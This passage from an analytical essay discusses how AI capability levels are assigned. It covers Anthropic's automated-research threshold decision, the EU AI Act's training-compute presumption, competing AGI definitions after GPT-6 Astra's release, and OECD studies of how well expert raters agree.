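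This objection seriously challenges the 80 percent figure. It is weaker against the claim that Anthropic has met its threshold, because the policy requires only that a large role for automation be plausible. Outsiders can't develop the argument much more, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

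### Met by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in the prospectus for its planned public share sale, and Zinner compares successive versions. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might recognize a significant acceleration only afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened once, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

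The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the later one concerns the company's research as a whole. But they show how different the decision is from an ordinary placement, in which someone tests a system and reports its level.

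There is good reason to allow expectations, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and a company that waits for them will act late. However, expectations are harder for outsiders to check than observations, which can be checked in principle. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

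The practical consequences are also less clear than they were for Opus 4. Anthropic's policy describes plans to record all critical AI development, look for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems, and test more systematically whether its models are safe. In the November 10 filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. If reaching a level changes little, treating a doubtful case as the higher level adds little burden and little protection.

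### Training compute as a substitute

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar presumption without requiring tests first. It places extra duties, such as testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents, on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

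A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit, so the presumption applies.

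The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to convince the European Commission. As with Opus 4, the model gets the stricter treatment until someone shows that this is unnecessary. The Commission can also put models below the limit into the class.

Compute has advantages over a test score. Two assessors with the same training records should get nearly the same figure, a developer can calculate it before training starts, and a model can't lower it by performing badly. So it is probably more reliable than any of the evidence in Anthropic's case. Its weakness is validity, because better training methods and more reasoning time can make a model more capable without more training compute. If METR is right that growth in compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, models just under a fixed compute limit could become more dangerous quite quickly.

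### A decision is not a measurement

People can use the rule for doubtful cases to decide how to act, but not to determine what a system can do. If a company applies safeguards when the probability that a system has reached the level is 5 percent, 19 out of 20 systems with that probability are below the level. Anyone who counts "High" models to track progress would count all 20. OpenAI is careful to say it "treats" a model as High, but people who repeat the classification can easily lose that distinction. Companies could avoid much of the confusion by publishing both the level they act on and their probability that the model has reached it.

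Defenders of the rule can reply that these levels were always meant for setting safeguards. That is fair for ASL-3, but researchers comparing systems and economists forecasting their effects need to know what the systems can actually do.

People also have to judge the probabilities and losses. Nobody has a good record of catastrophes from which to calculate C2, and the table above shows that raising it from 20 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 4.8 to 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent, almost every capable model would get the safeguards. An assessor could choose loss values to get a preferred answer, much as one could choose a cut score.

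Still, rough numbers are often enough to apply the rule. If two assessors put the probability at 10 and 60 percent, with costs of 1 and 20, both would apply the safeguards. They would do so even if the second cost were 10. Disagreement changes the decision only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and stating the costs openly at least lets assessors see what they disagree about.

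### The assessor's interest

In all three companies' frameworks, the developer decides whether its own model has reached a level. The developer pays for the safeguards, but other people bear much of the harm if safeguards are missing, so it has a reason to set C2 too low. Anthropic can also change the definitions. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February.

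A developer sometimes has an interest in assigning the higher level. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a planned sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to speed up its own research. Investors might therefore welcome news that Anthropic had met its threshold, even if regulators did not. Contracts whose terms change when AGI arrives can create similar incentives. Even a classification that looks cautious therefore needs checking, though none of this shows that Anthropic judged wrongly.

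Outside review is the obvious remedy. Without METR, the public would not have known how close Anthropic's private figures were to 2. But although METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, Anthropic controlled which evidence readers could see. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

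In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has also begun to publish some figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Teams with the same access could estimate the probability separately, and their disagreement would show how much a placement depends on who makes it.

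## The view that there is no single correct level to find

Teams with the same access to the same evidence could still place a system at different levels if they mean different things by the level. Some researchers think this is the real obstacle, and that neither better tests nor outside review will remove it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Rival definitions of a level give different verdicts on the same system.
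2. The definitions differ because people value and measure different things, so more evidence about the system will not reconcile them.
3. Therefore no verdict is correct apart from a chosen definition.

The argument is mostly about AGI, but it applies to any level that covers many abilities. An employer who wants finished work can define "Expert" differently from a researcher who wants to know how fast a system learns.

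### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Greg Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". But *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) cites a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that people have their own definitions, and that Astra or a model just before or after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Checking that claim would require a survey of people's definitions as well as a test of Astra.

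Three days after the release, Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI would be able to build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang answered then that AGI was already here, and added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). In September he gave no definition, so nobody can tell whether he meant the same thing both times.

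Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

Forrester, a consulting firm, uses a definition from August 2025 in which AGI is software that pursues goals across different fields by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. The first of its four stages, "competent" AGI, only has to work in one field under close supervision. Forrester thinks Astra just about qualifies for this stage, because it wrote its own tools while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games and learned during a session, although afterwards it kept none of what it had learned. This is a low bar, and a system that works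 in only one field would count as narrow in the 2023 grid.

Marcus sets a much higher standard. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, chose ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. Brundage bet that it would. According to a forum thread titled *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus knew of no AI that had done even one of the tasks when Astra came out. Forrester accuses critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts toward superintelligence, and notes that Marcus also helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. But the bet is older than that definition, so Marcus did not invent the ten tasks to exclude Astra.

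ARC Prize follows the AI researcher François Chollet in judging systems by how well they learn. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do. It considers Astra a major milestone but does not claim it is AGI, because the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and the company has a benchmark for such work, GDPval. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials for Astra left out GDPval.

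| Definition | In writing since | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | 2018 | undecided, no GDPval score in the launch materials |
| Chollet's learning efficiency, as ARC Prize applies it | 2019 | strong result on one test, no claim of AGI |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | 2024 | not met, as far as Marcus knew |
| Forrester's first stage | August 2025 | barely met |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | October 2025 | undecided, no official score |

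The first premise is therefore true. Forrester and Marcus both wrote their definitions well before Astra came out, and they give opposite answers. However, two of the five results are undecided only because nobody has published the scores, and more evidence would settle those.

The AGI Society found similar gaps when it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something that its designers can't explain from its design.

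The comparison also raises the question of what counts as one system. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra then formalized and verified the proof. The solution would count as evidence of AGI if OpenAI's technology were judged as a whole, but an assessment of Astra alone would include only that later work.

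### One claim and five kinds of definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026), by the management researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones, makes a more systematic comparison. It examines the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones worded this claim himself or herself, reconstructing it from arguments that were common between 2023 and 2025, and applied five families of definition to it, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

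| Family | What counts as an achievement | Is it AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | doing tasks better than people | yes | if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | replacing human workers | undecided | no evidence about the labor market |
| DeepMind's levels | a place in the grid | no | systems were at Emerging |
| Psychometric | matching an educated adult in every ability | no | serious gaps, such as long-term memory |
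| Learning efficiency | acquiring unfamiliar skills quickly | no | best competition entry solved 24 percent of hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles |

Aguilera Briones also considers a sixth position, which rejects the idea of a single shared definition and so gives no verdict.

The study's most useful finding is that the standard set by the phrase "well-educated adult" depends on the definition used. A performance definition requires a system only to beat this adult on a selection of tasks, while the psychometric one requires it to match the adult across the whole range of abilities. The claim uses the demanding-sounding phrase but relies only on the easier test, and people who repeat it may not notice the difference.

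The study supports the first premise less strongly than its table suggests, though. The only "yes" comes from a definition that Aguilera Briones assembled from common formulations and that nobody had proposed in that exact form. This definition gets the lowest of three grades on four of the study's five criteria for a usable definition, because it does not specify the breadth of the tasks, whom to compare the system with, whether the system must act on its own, or how the rules may change. The three definitions that give a "no" all do better. So the study mainly shows that a loose definition can give a different answer from several careful ones, which is a good reason to stop using the loose one.

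Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring alone. Aguilera Briones calls the work a demonstration, not a validation, and asks for independent raters to apply the criteria and for other people to choose the cases. Until then, it is unclear whether a second rater would produce the same table.

### Why more evidence might not help

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the clearest case for the second premise in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They think the word "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus, since people who use it seem to share a goal when they don't. They also object to treating its definition as a purely technical matter. For example, a definition based on economically valuable work gives no direct credit for unpaid care, and more accurate measurement would not show whether that choice is right.

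Some who hold this view compare AGI with fairness, which researchers have defined in several mathematically incompatible ways. For example, a bank might want its lending software to reject reliable borrowers at the same rate in two groups, and to approve unreliable borrowers at the same rate in both. Or it might want an approval to be equally good evidence of reliability in each group. If the groups repay at different rates, imperfect software generally can't meet both standards. More data about the software would show how well it meets each standard, but not which one the bank should prefer.

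"Generality" has the same problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings researchers give the term, including success on many set tasks, the capacity to be trained for any task, and success on kinds of data a system has not seen before. A system can be general in one of these senses but not in another.

Their paper recommends that AI researchers pursue several specific goals instead of one vague one. It doesn't follow that every capability level is arbitrary. They even credit Morris and colleagues, whose 2023 paper openly calls for people to examine their disagreements about AGI, with avoiding the illusion of consensus for that reason.

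Chollet's definition of intelligence shows how the choice of what to measure can change a comparison. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, he argued in 2019 that benchmark scores measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. Suppose two systems both solve 80 percent of a set of puzzles, one after ten practice examples and the other after ten million. If they started with the same knowledge, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, but an employer who only needs the puzzles solved would have no reason to prefer it.

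Even a comparison of "efficiency" depends on whether it counts actions or money. In the ARC-AGI-3 run that ARC Prize compared with people, Astra needed fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the median person who completed the level. But Astra was much less efficient than people in money. The run cost $17,332, and ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. The same money would have bought around 1,350 human attempts, and the test has far fewer games than that. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubt that the ARC tests avoid the usual problems of benchmarks, since developers and journalists chase high scores on them too.

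Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts the conclusion in mathematical form. A system's general performance is

G = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ

Here A is the system, τ is a task, B is the budget of computing power, time and other resources, and Π measures how well the system does the task within that budget. E is the average over tasks drawn from the task mix μ. Suppose a system succeeds on 95 percent of text tasks and 40 percent of video tasks. If nine tasks in ten involve text, its average is 89.5 percent. If half do, its average is 67.5 percent. With a cut score of 80 percent, the same system passes under the first mix and fails under the second.

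Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI without a stated task mix, measure and budget are "not false but undefined". Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can take away a system's AGI status. For an average like the one above, however, replacing 1 percent of the tasks can move the result by at most one percentage point, so only a system very close to the cut score could lose its status this way.

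"Undefined" also seems too strong for clear cases. People disagree about how much money makes someone rich, but a billionaire is rich on any sensible definition. Similarly, a system that met every serious definition of AGI would be AGI, whichever definition we preferred. New evidence can show systems getting closer to that point. In 2025, the learning-efficiency family of definitions counted against AGI because the best entry solved only 24 percent of the puzzles. A year later, Astra beat the typical human player on a newer test from the same organization. The second premise is therefore right about systems that meet some definitions and fail others, but it does not show that the disagreement will last.

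### Fixing the definition first

People who use capability levels can accept the whole argument and still assign them. Whether a runner is the fastest in the world depends on the distance, but there is a factual answer for 100 meters. Similarly, Marcus and Brundage's judges can reach a firm verdict on whether a system has done eight of the ten tasks, even if nobody else thinks those tasks define AGI. It does not follow from the argument that assessors who share a definition will disagree or be wrong.

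Writing the definition down beforehand stops people from choosing one to suit the results, but only if the definition is precise enough. Forrester had its criteria ready 13 months early but still had to decide whether learning that disappears after a session counts as learning.

A fixed definition also needs someone with the authority to apply it. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once made some commercial rights depend on the arrival of AGI. As Aguilera Briones describes the public record, OpenAI at first had the authority to decide whether AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. They have not explained why, so the change doesn't prove that the definition was unworkable. But both companies had strong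 financial reasons to be precise, and they still revised the arrangement twice in six months.

### Publishing a profile instead

Another reply is to stop looking for a single verdict. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. An ability profile, such as the ten scores that make up Hendrycks and colleagues' total, doesn't need a single test. Forrester and Marcus could agree on every score in the profile and still disagree about the term "AGI".

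A profile of scores works well for people who want to know what a system can do. It removes much less of the disagreement than it seems to, because somebody still has to decide which abilities it includes. Hendrycks and colleagues' profile omits physical skills and performance in paid work. Someone who cares mainly about those would learn little from it, however accurate the ten scores were.

Profiles of test scores can also miss how a system behaves outside the tests. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. This objection is about validity, and better measurement could answer at least part of it. A profile alone also can't settle a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a safety rule applies. People still have to choose which scores matter, so they face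 the same disagreement about values.

### The temperature analogy

A more hopeful reply is that people can improve a concept and the instruments for measuring it at the same time. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the history of temperature this way in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

Early researchers studying temperature faced a circular problem. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed a thermometer they could already trust. They solved this in small steps. They first built instruments that roughly agreed with the feeling of hot and cold, then began to trust the instruments over the feeling because the instruments were more consistent. They then looked for fixed points, and found that even the boiling point of water varied with conditions they had to learn to control.

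In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat, and physicists used his definition to correct the gas thermometers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage relies on an imperfect earlier one and then corrects it.

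Researchers can apply Regnault's test to a definition of AGI by changing something that shouldn't matter under that definition, such as who picks the tasks, and checking whether the verdict stays the same. The loose performance definition fails because whoever makes the claim can change the verdict by choosing other tasks. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this benchmark needs work too. Regnault's test requires no agreement about values, so it can rule out bad definitions while people still argue about the good ones.

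A test can't choose between two definitions that both pass it. Regnault's thermometers were all supposed to measure the same quantity, so when they disagreed, at least one of them was wrong. OpenAI's charter and Chollet's definition define different things. A system that does most paid work superbly after enormous training, but is slow to learn anything new, would meet the first definition and fail the second, and even perfect measurement would confirm both results.

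The analogy is somewhat better than this suggests, because values can also change as people learn. Many people once considered chess a mark of general intelligence, and changed their minds when computers that could do little else became good at it. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a moving goalpost, but it was also a reasonable correction, much like giving up mercury. But a physicist can convert an old reading to a newer scale, while scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, as Aguilera Briones points out, are not directly comparable. The paper sets a sensible standard for a stable definition, which is that each revision should be announced, apply only to future cases, and keep the old results interpretable.

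Tests of a single ability, such as remembering new information for weeks, can improve as temperature measurement did, because people broadly agree on what they want to measure and can use their first tests to build better ones. An overall level is more like health, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention as another concept that depends on values. Doctors can measure blood pressure and lung capacity ever more accurately, but no instrument can measure how much a painful knee should count against a strong heart. A committee could agree on a weighting that different doctors apply consistently, but the weighting would still be the committee's choice.

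## How far expert raters agree with one another

Even after a committee agrees on a definition, it needs raters who apply it in the same way. The most detailed evidence on whether they do comes from an OECD study published in 2023. In 2021, the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer each question in a literacy and numeracy test for adults. They were judging AI from before ChatGPT, so their ratings are out of date, but the study is still useful evidence about expert judgement because everyone rated the same concrete questions and the OECD recorded how the votes were split.

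### How the study worked

The questions came from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD has given to about 250,000 people aged 16 to 65. Its 57 literacy questions require finding or interpreting information in texts such as job advertisements and emails. Its 56 numeracy questions involve everyday calculations, tables, maps and graphs.

In a pilot in 2016, 11 experts had met for two days and answered Yes, No or Maybe. Some chose Maybe when they didn't know, while others meant a weak Yes. The OECD therefore switched to five ratings, 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, where 0 meant that AI could not do the task, 50 meant "maybe" and 100 meant that it could. Experts could also answer "Don't know". The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes the procedure:

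1. The experts had a week to read the questions.
2. Over the next two weeks, each expert rated them separately in an online survey.
3. Ten days later they met online for four hours. Each expert had a sheet comparing his or her ratings with the group's average, and they discussed the questions that had divided them most.
4. They could then go back and change their ratings.

Nobody had built AI systems for this test, so the experts had to imagine them. Under the instructions, an imaginary team had one year and 1 million US dollars to adapt existing techniques into one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

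To combine the ratings, the OECD counted 75 and 100 as Yes and 0 and 25 as No, ignored the other answers, and took the majority answer to each question. AI's estimated score was the share of these majority answers that were Yes.

### Literacy and numeracy

The experts agreed fairly well about literacy. According to the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, a simple majority agreed on 54 of the 57 questions and a two-thirds majority agreed on 48, although individual experts' estimates of the share of questions AI could answer ranged from 46 to 100 percent.

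When the OECD gave cautious ratings less weight, the number of two-thirds majorities fell to 30. For example, seven cautious Yes votes out of nine count as only 5.25, short of the six needed. The experts often favored the same answer without being sure of it, and 20 percent of their ratings were Maybe or Don't know.

In numeracy, the experts were more certain but agreed much less. Only 12 percent of the ratings were uncertain, but two-thirds of the experts agreed on just 18 of 56 questions, or 3 with the weighting. In September 2022, the OECD brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning to resolve the disagreement, but they disagreed too. The figures here include their ratings. Of all 15 experts, five gave AI an average between 0 and 20 percent, and four gave it an average between 80 and 100 percent.

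The majorities on the numeracy questions were weak, as a comparison with coin tosses shows. The coin-toss figures below are adjusted for the experts who gave no clear answer on each question, and are based on the assumption that the average majority counts only Yes and No votes.

| | Literacy | Literacy, if experts had tossed coins | Numeracy | Numeracy, if experts had tossed coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
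| Average share of votes on the winning side | 78% | 64% | 62% | 61% |
| Questions with a two-thirds majority | 48 of 57 | about 21 | 18 of 56 | about 15 |

Many of the numeracy experts consistently gave the opposite answers to other experts, so their disagreement did not come from guessing. Because the two camps were almost equal in size, the result depended on who happened to be on the panel, and one vote often decided a question.

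The headline estimates don't show how widely the experts disagreed. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* concludes that AI could outperform 90 percent of adults in literacy and 57 to 88 percent in numeracy. The experts' opinions on numeracy varied far more than that range, which probably reflects whether AI is counted as matching adults at Level 2 or Level 3 of the survey's scale. Adults at Level 2 answer 52 percent of the numeracy questions correctly, so the five most pessimistic experts would have put AI well below them.

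### Why the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed mainly because some ignored the instruction to imagine a single system. They treated each question, or each group of similar questions, as a separate problem and asked whether someone could train a system to solve it. Others imagined one system for the whole test and for similar questions that weren't in it. The experts who treated the questions separately gave higher ratings.

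One numeracy question shows a salesperson's travel log and asks how much she should be reimbursed for her last trip, which takes one multiplication and one addition to work out. Optimists argued that developers could train a question-answering system on enough similar tables. Pessimists accepted that this might work for travel logs, but doubted that the same system could handle all the maps, pictures and graphs.

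Both camps believed much the same thing about AI. In the discussion, they agreed that a collection of narrow systems could solve the test and that AI with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. They were answering different questions, as people do when they define AGI differently.

Similar assumptions affected the literacy ratings. Some experts rated AI highly because they thought a system could find many answers by matching the wording of the question to a passage. Others rated it lower because they thought passing the whole test would require understanding the text.

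The test added confusion because its designers took for granted abilities that nearly all adults have. In the pilot, the experts gave AI its lowest numeracy rating on a question about counting bottles in a photograph. The counting was easy for a machine, but packaging hid parts of the bottles. A low rating on this question reflects limits in vision more than in numeracy.

The second panel had clearer instructions and understood that it should rate one system for the whole test. Its members disagreed instead about whether to allow for future progress in AI. Three thought AI was advancing so quickly that the imaginary team would succeed within its year. The fourth rated existing techniques, but agreed that AI would probably pass the test within a year.

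The experts disagreed partly about facts. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed the OECD's methods, point out that no expert can follow thousands of AI tests, and that a specialist in language may not know about recent progress in vision.

### Which results survive a different voting rule

The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* gives AI's overall score under three versions of the majority rule:

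| Rule | Literacy score | Literacy questions decided | Numeracy score | Numeracy questions decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No | 80% | 54 of 57 | 66% | 53 of 56 |
| Weighted by confidence | 81% | 53 of 57 | 67% | 42 of 56 |
| Weighted, with Maybe as half a Yes | 83% | 54 of 57 | 73% | 48 of 56 |

The literacy score hardly changes. AI also does better on easy literacy questions than on hard ones under every rule, and better in literacy than in numeracy.

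It is misleading that the numeracy score looks almost as stable, because the weighted rule leaves a quarter of the questions undecided and a score can stay the same while the experts behind it disagree completely. The second panel's overall results were also close to the first panel's, which mostly shows that both panels contained a similar mixture of views.

In both subjects, results for the hardest questions are sensitive to how the ratings are combined. In literacy, requiring a two-thirds majority raises AI's score on these questions from 70 to 86 percent, because it drops three disputed questions, two of which had counted against AI. In numeracy, the weighting lowers the score from 40 percent (two of five questions) to 25 percent (one of four).

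Comparisons over time show the same difference between the subjects. In literacy, AI's score rose from 55 percent in 2016 to 80 percent in 2021, which fits the arrival of large language models in between. In numeracy, the experts' ratings implied that AI got worse, by 16 percentage points on Level 3 questions and 35 on the hardest ones. The OECD calls this decline implausible, so at least one panel was badly wrong about numeracy. It suggests that the 2016 panel may have been too optimistic.

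### Whether the experts were right

The best check comes from a different test, the OECD's PISA for 15-year-olds. In 2022 the OECD asked experts to rate AI on PISA science questions, and researchers later gave 16 of them to GPT-3.5, which already existed when the experts made their ratings. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) reports that the model solved 12. If an average rating above 50 percent counts as predicting that AI would solve a question, the experts were right on 13 of the 16. Their average ratings on the other three were close to 50 percent, at 47, 55 and 62.

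The experts were right about 13 questions, only one more than someone who answered Yes every time would have been. They recognized two of the four questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, which is encouraging but too little evidence to support the OECD's conclusion that experts can correctly assess current AI.

Other PISA results fit the experts' view that AI was better with language than with numbers. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports that GPT-3.5 solved 73 percent of the reading questions. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that in mathematics GPT-3.5 solved 35 percent and its successor GPT-4 solved 40 percent in March 2023, while students averaged 51 percent.

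The mathematics results are well below the 66 percent that the panels had given AI in adult numeracy. This suggests that the pessimists had a better idea of what a single general system could do at the time. But the results don't refute the optimists, because school mathematics is a different test and these were ordinary chatbots, whereas the experts had imagined a system that a team had spent a year adapting.

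The experts also predicted that AI would solve both adult tests completely by 2026. On numeracy, they seem to have agreed more closely about AI's future ability than about its ability at the time. Later results are consistent with their prediction. Kaya and Yavuz, in *Can Generative AI and ChatGPT Break Human Supremacy in Mathematics*, found that GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o did better than most students on 60 mathematics tasks from a national American school test.

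### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer. This can be flattering. If two raters each say Yes 90 percent of the time, they will agree in 82 percent of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these raters agree in 85 percent of cases, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Baret and colleagues report that kappa was generally low in the OECD's studies.

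Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but can handle more than two raters and missing answers. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can also give small disagreements less weight than large ones. A common rule of thumb is to require an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

Newer studies suggest that others have had the same difficulty as the OECD. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far current AI could automate work tasks. At least two experts rated each task, and alpha was 0.54. True agreement may have been lower, because the researchers added reviews to keep each task's ratings from spreading too widely.

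*MedSkillAudit* (2026) studied a task closer to assigning capability levels. Two experts assigned 75 add-on "skills" for medical research agents to ordered levels of fitness for release. They chose the same level for 37 percent of the skills and were at least two levels apart on a quarter. The study also compared an automated audit with the experts' consensus. The average scores differed by only 1.4 points out of 100, but 95 percent of the differences on individual skills would be expected to fall between −29 and +26 points. Raters whose average scores are close can therefore still assign different levels to the same skill.

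Some of these gaps come from raters' personal standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers to people with mental health problems. One expert gave 92 percent of the answers a 2 for respecting boundaries, including 96 percent of those that a colleague gave a 4. Averaging more ratings from the same people would not remove this difference, because it is not random. Subtracting two points from the colleague's scores would not help much either, because a rater who gives nearly every answer a 2 provides almost no information about which answers are better.

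Agreement also depends on the evidence raters receive. *AgentStripes* (2026) repeated its capability ratings of AI agents with new panels of judges. About 13 percent of the ratings changed when only the panel was new, and 25 percent changed when the file of evidence was new too. In the second case, more than half of the changes concerned whether there was enough evidence to give a rating. When both panels gave a rating, they chose the same one 84 percent of the time and were almost never more than one step apart. The judges may have been AI models, so this is better evidence about the procedure than about human experts. It still suggests that two assessors should at least start from the same file.

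### What better procedures can repair

Researchers have developed several ways to collect expert judgements. Baret and colleagues divide them by how much the experts interact:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| One-shot survey | Experts answer alone, and the organizers average the answers. |
| Classical method | Organizers first test the experts and then give more weight to those who did well. |
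| Delphi | Experts answer alone and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own, sometimes over several rounds. |
| IDEA | Experts answer test questions and the real ones alone, discuss them, and answer again alone. Test results determine the weights. |
| Nominal group | Experts give private estimates before and after a discussion, and the organizers average the final ones. |
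| Sheffield method | A facilitator leads a discussion toward a consensus. |

In 2021, the OECD used a modified Delphi method in which 11 experts rated AI separately before discussing their answers. This kept confident speakers from swaying the others and showed the OECD how much the experts disagreed. The method is meant to bring experts closer to agreement by having them revise their ratings, but none of them changed any. Baret and colleagues explain that experts often said in the meeting how they would now answer, but did not go back through the 113-question survey. The published figures therefore leave out whatever the experts learned from one another. A short second survey, limited to the disputed questions, might have captured it.

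Clearer instructions can make raters answer the same question, but stating a rule is not enough. The OECD told the first panel to imagine one system per subject. It asked the second panel to describe that system before rating it, which works better because it reveals hidden assumptions. The standard deviation of the experts' average numeracy ratings was 35 points in the first panel and 24 in the second. It is unclear how much the new instructions helped, because the second panel had only four members, all specialists, and the standard deviation in the 2016 pilot was 22 points with the old instructions.

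**Anchor examples** show raters what a scale or task covers. The second panel received nine sample questions of varying difficulty. Examples with agreed scores could also reduce differences in personal standards, such as those among the mental health raters. Detailed descriptions with sample questions may partly explain why the human raters in ADeLe agreed fairly well, although they rated the demands of questions, which is probably easier than rating the abilities of AI.

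Adding experts helps less than one might expect. For the PISA science study, the OECD contacted 189 people to recruit 33 new raters, nearly half of them graduate students. The new raters' average confidence that AI could solve the questions was 5 to 11 points lower than that of 12 experts who already worked with the project, but the pattern was the same. The OECD decided that large panels were not worth the cost. Averaging experts' ratings, like combining benchmarks, also doesn't remove mistakes that most of the field shares.

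None of these procedures can supply knowledge the experts lack. Giving more weight to experts who predict AI's results well could help, and researchers can identify them by running a model on some of the questions. Baret and colleagues warn that good weights are hard to obtain and that experts may resent being weighted.

The 11 computer scientists found literacy easier to rate than numeracy because researchers had already built many language systems and tests for them. Numeracy had received less attention, so the experts had less evidence. The OECD eventually turned to direct tests of AI, partly because its experts kept citing such tests to justify their ratings. Its later AI Capability Indicators still rely on expert judgement where tests are missing, which is where experts are likely to be least reliable.

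## How the human comparison group and the test conditions change the level

Even when assessors test a system directly and agree fully on the tasks and the marking, they can place it a whole level higher or lower depending on which people they compare it with and the conditions under which those people and the system take the test.

### Which people

The main schemes use different comparison groups, and the 2023 grid even changes groups between levels.

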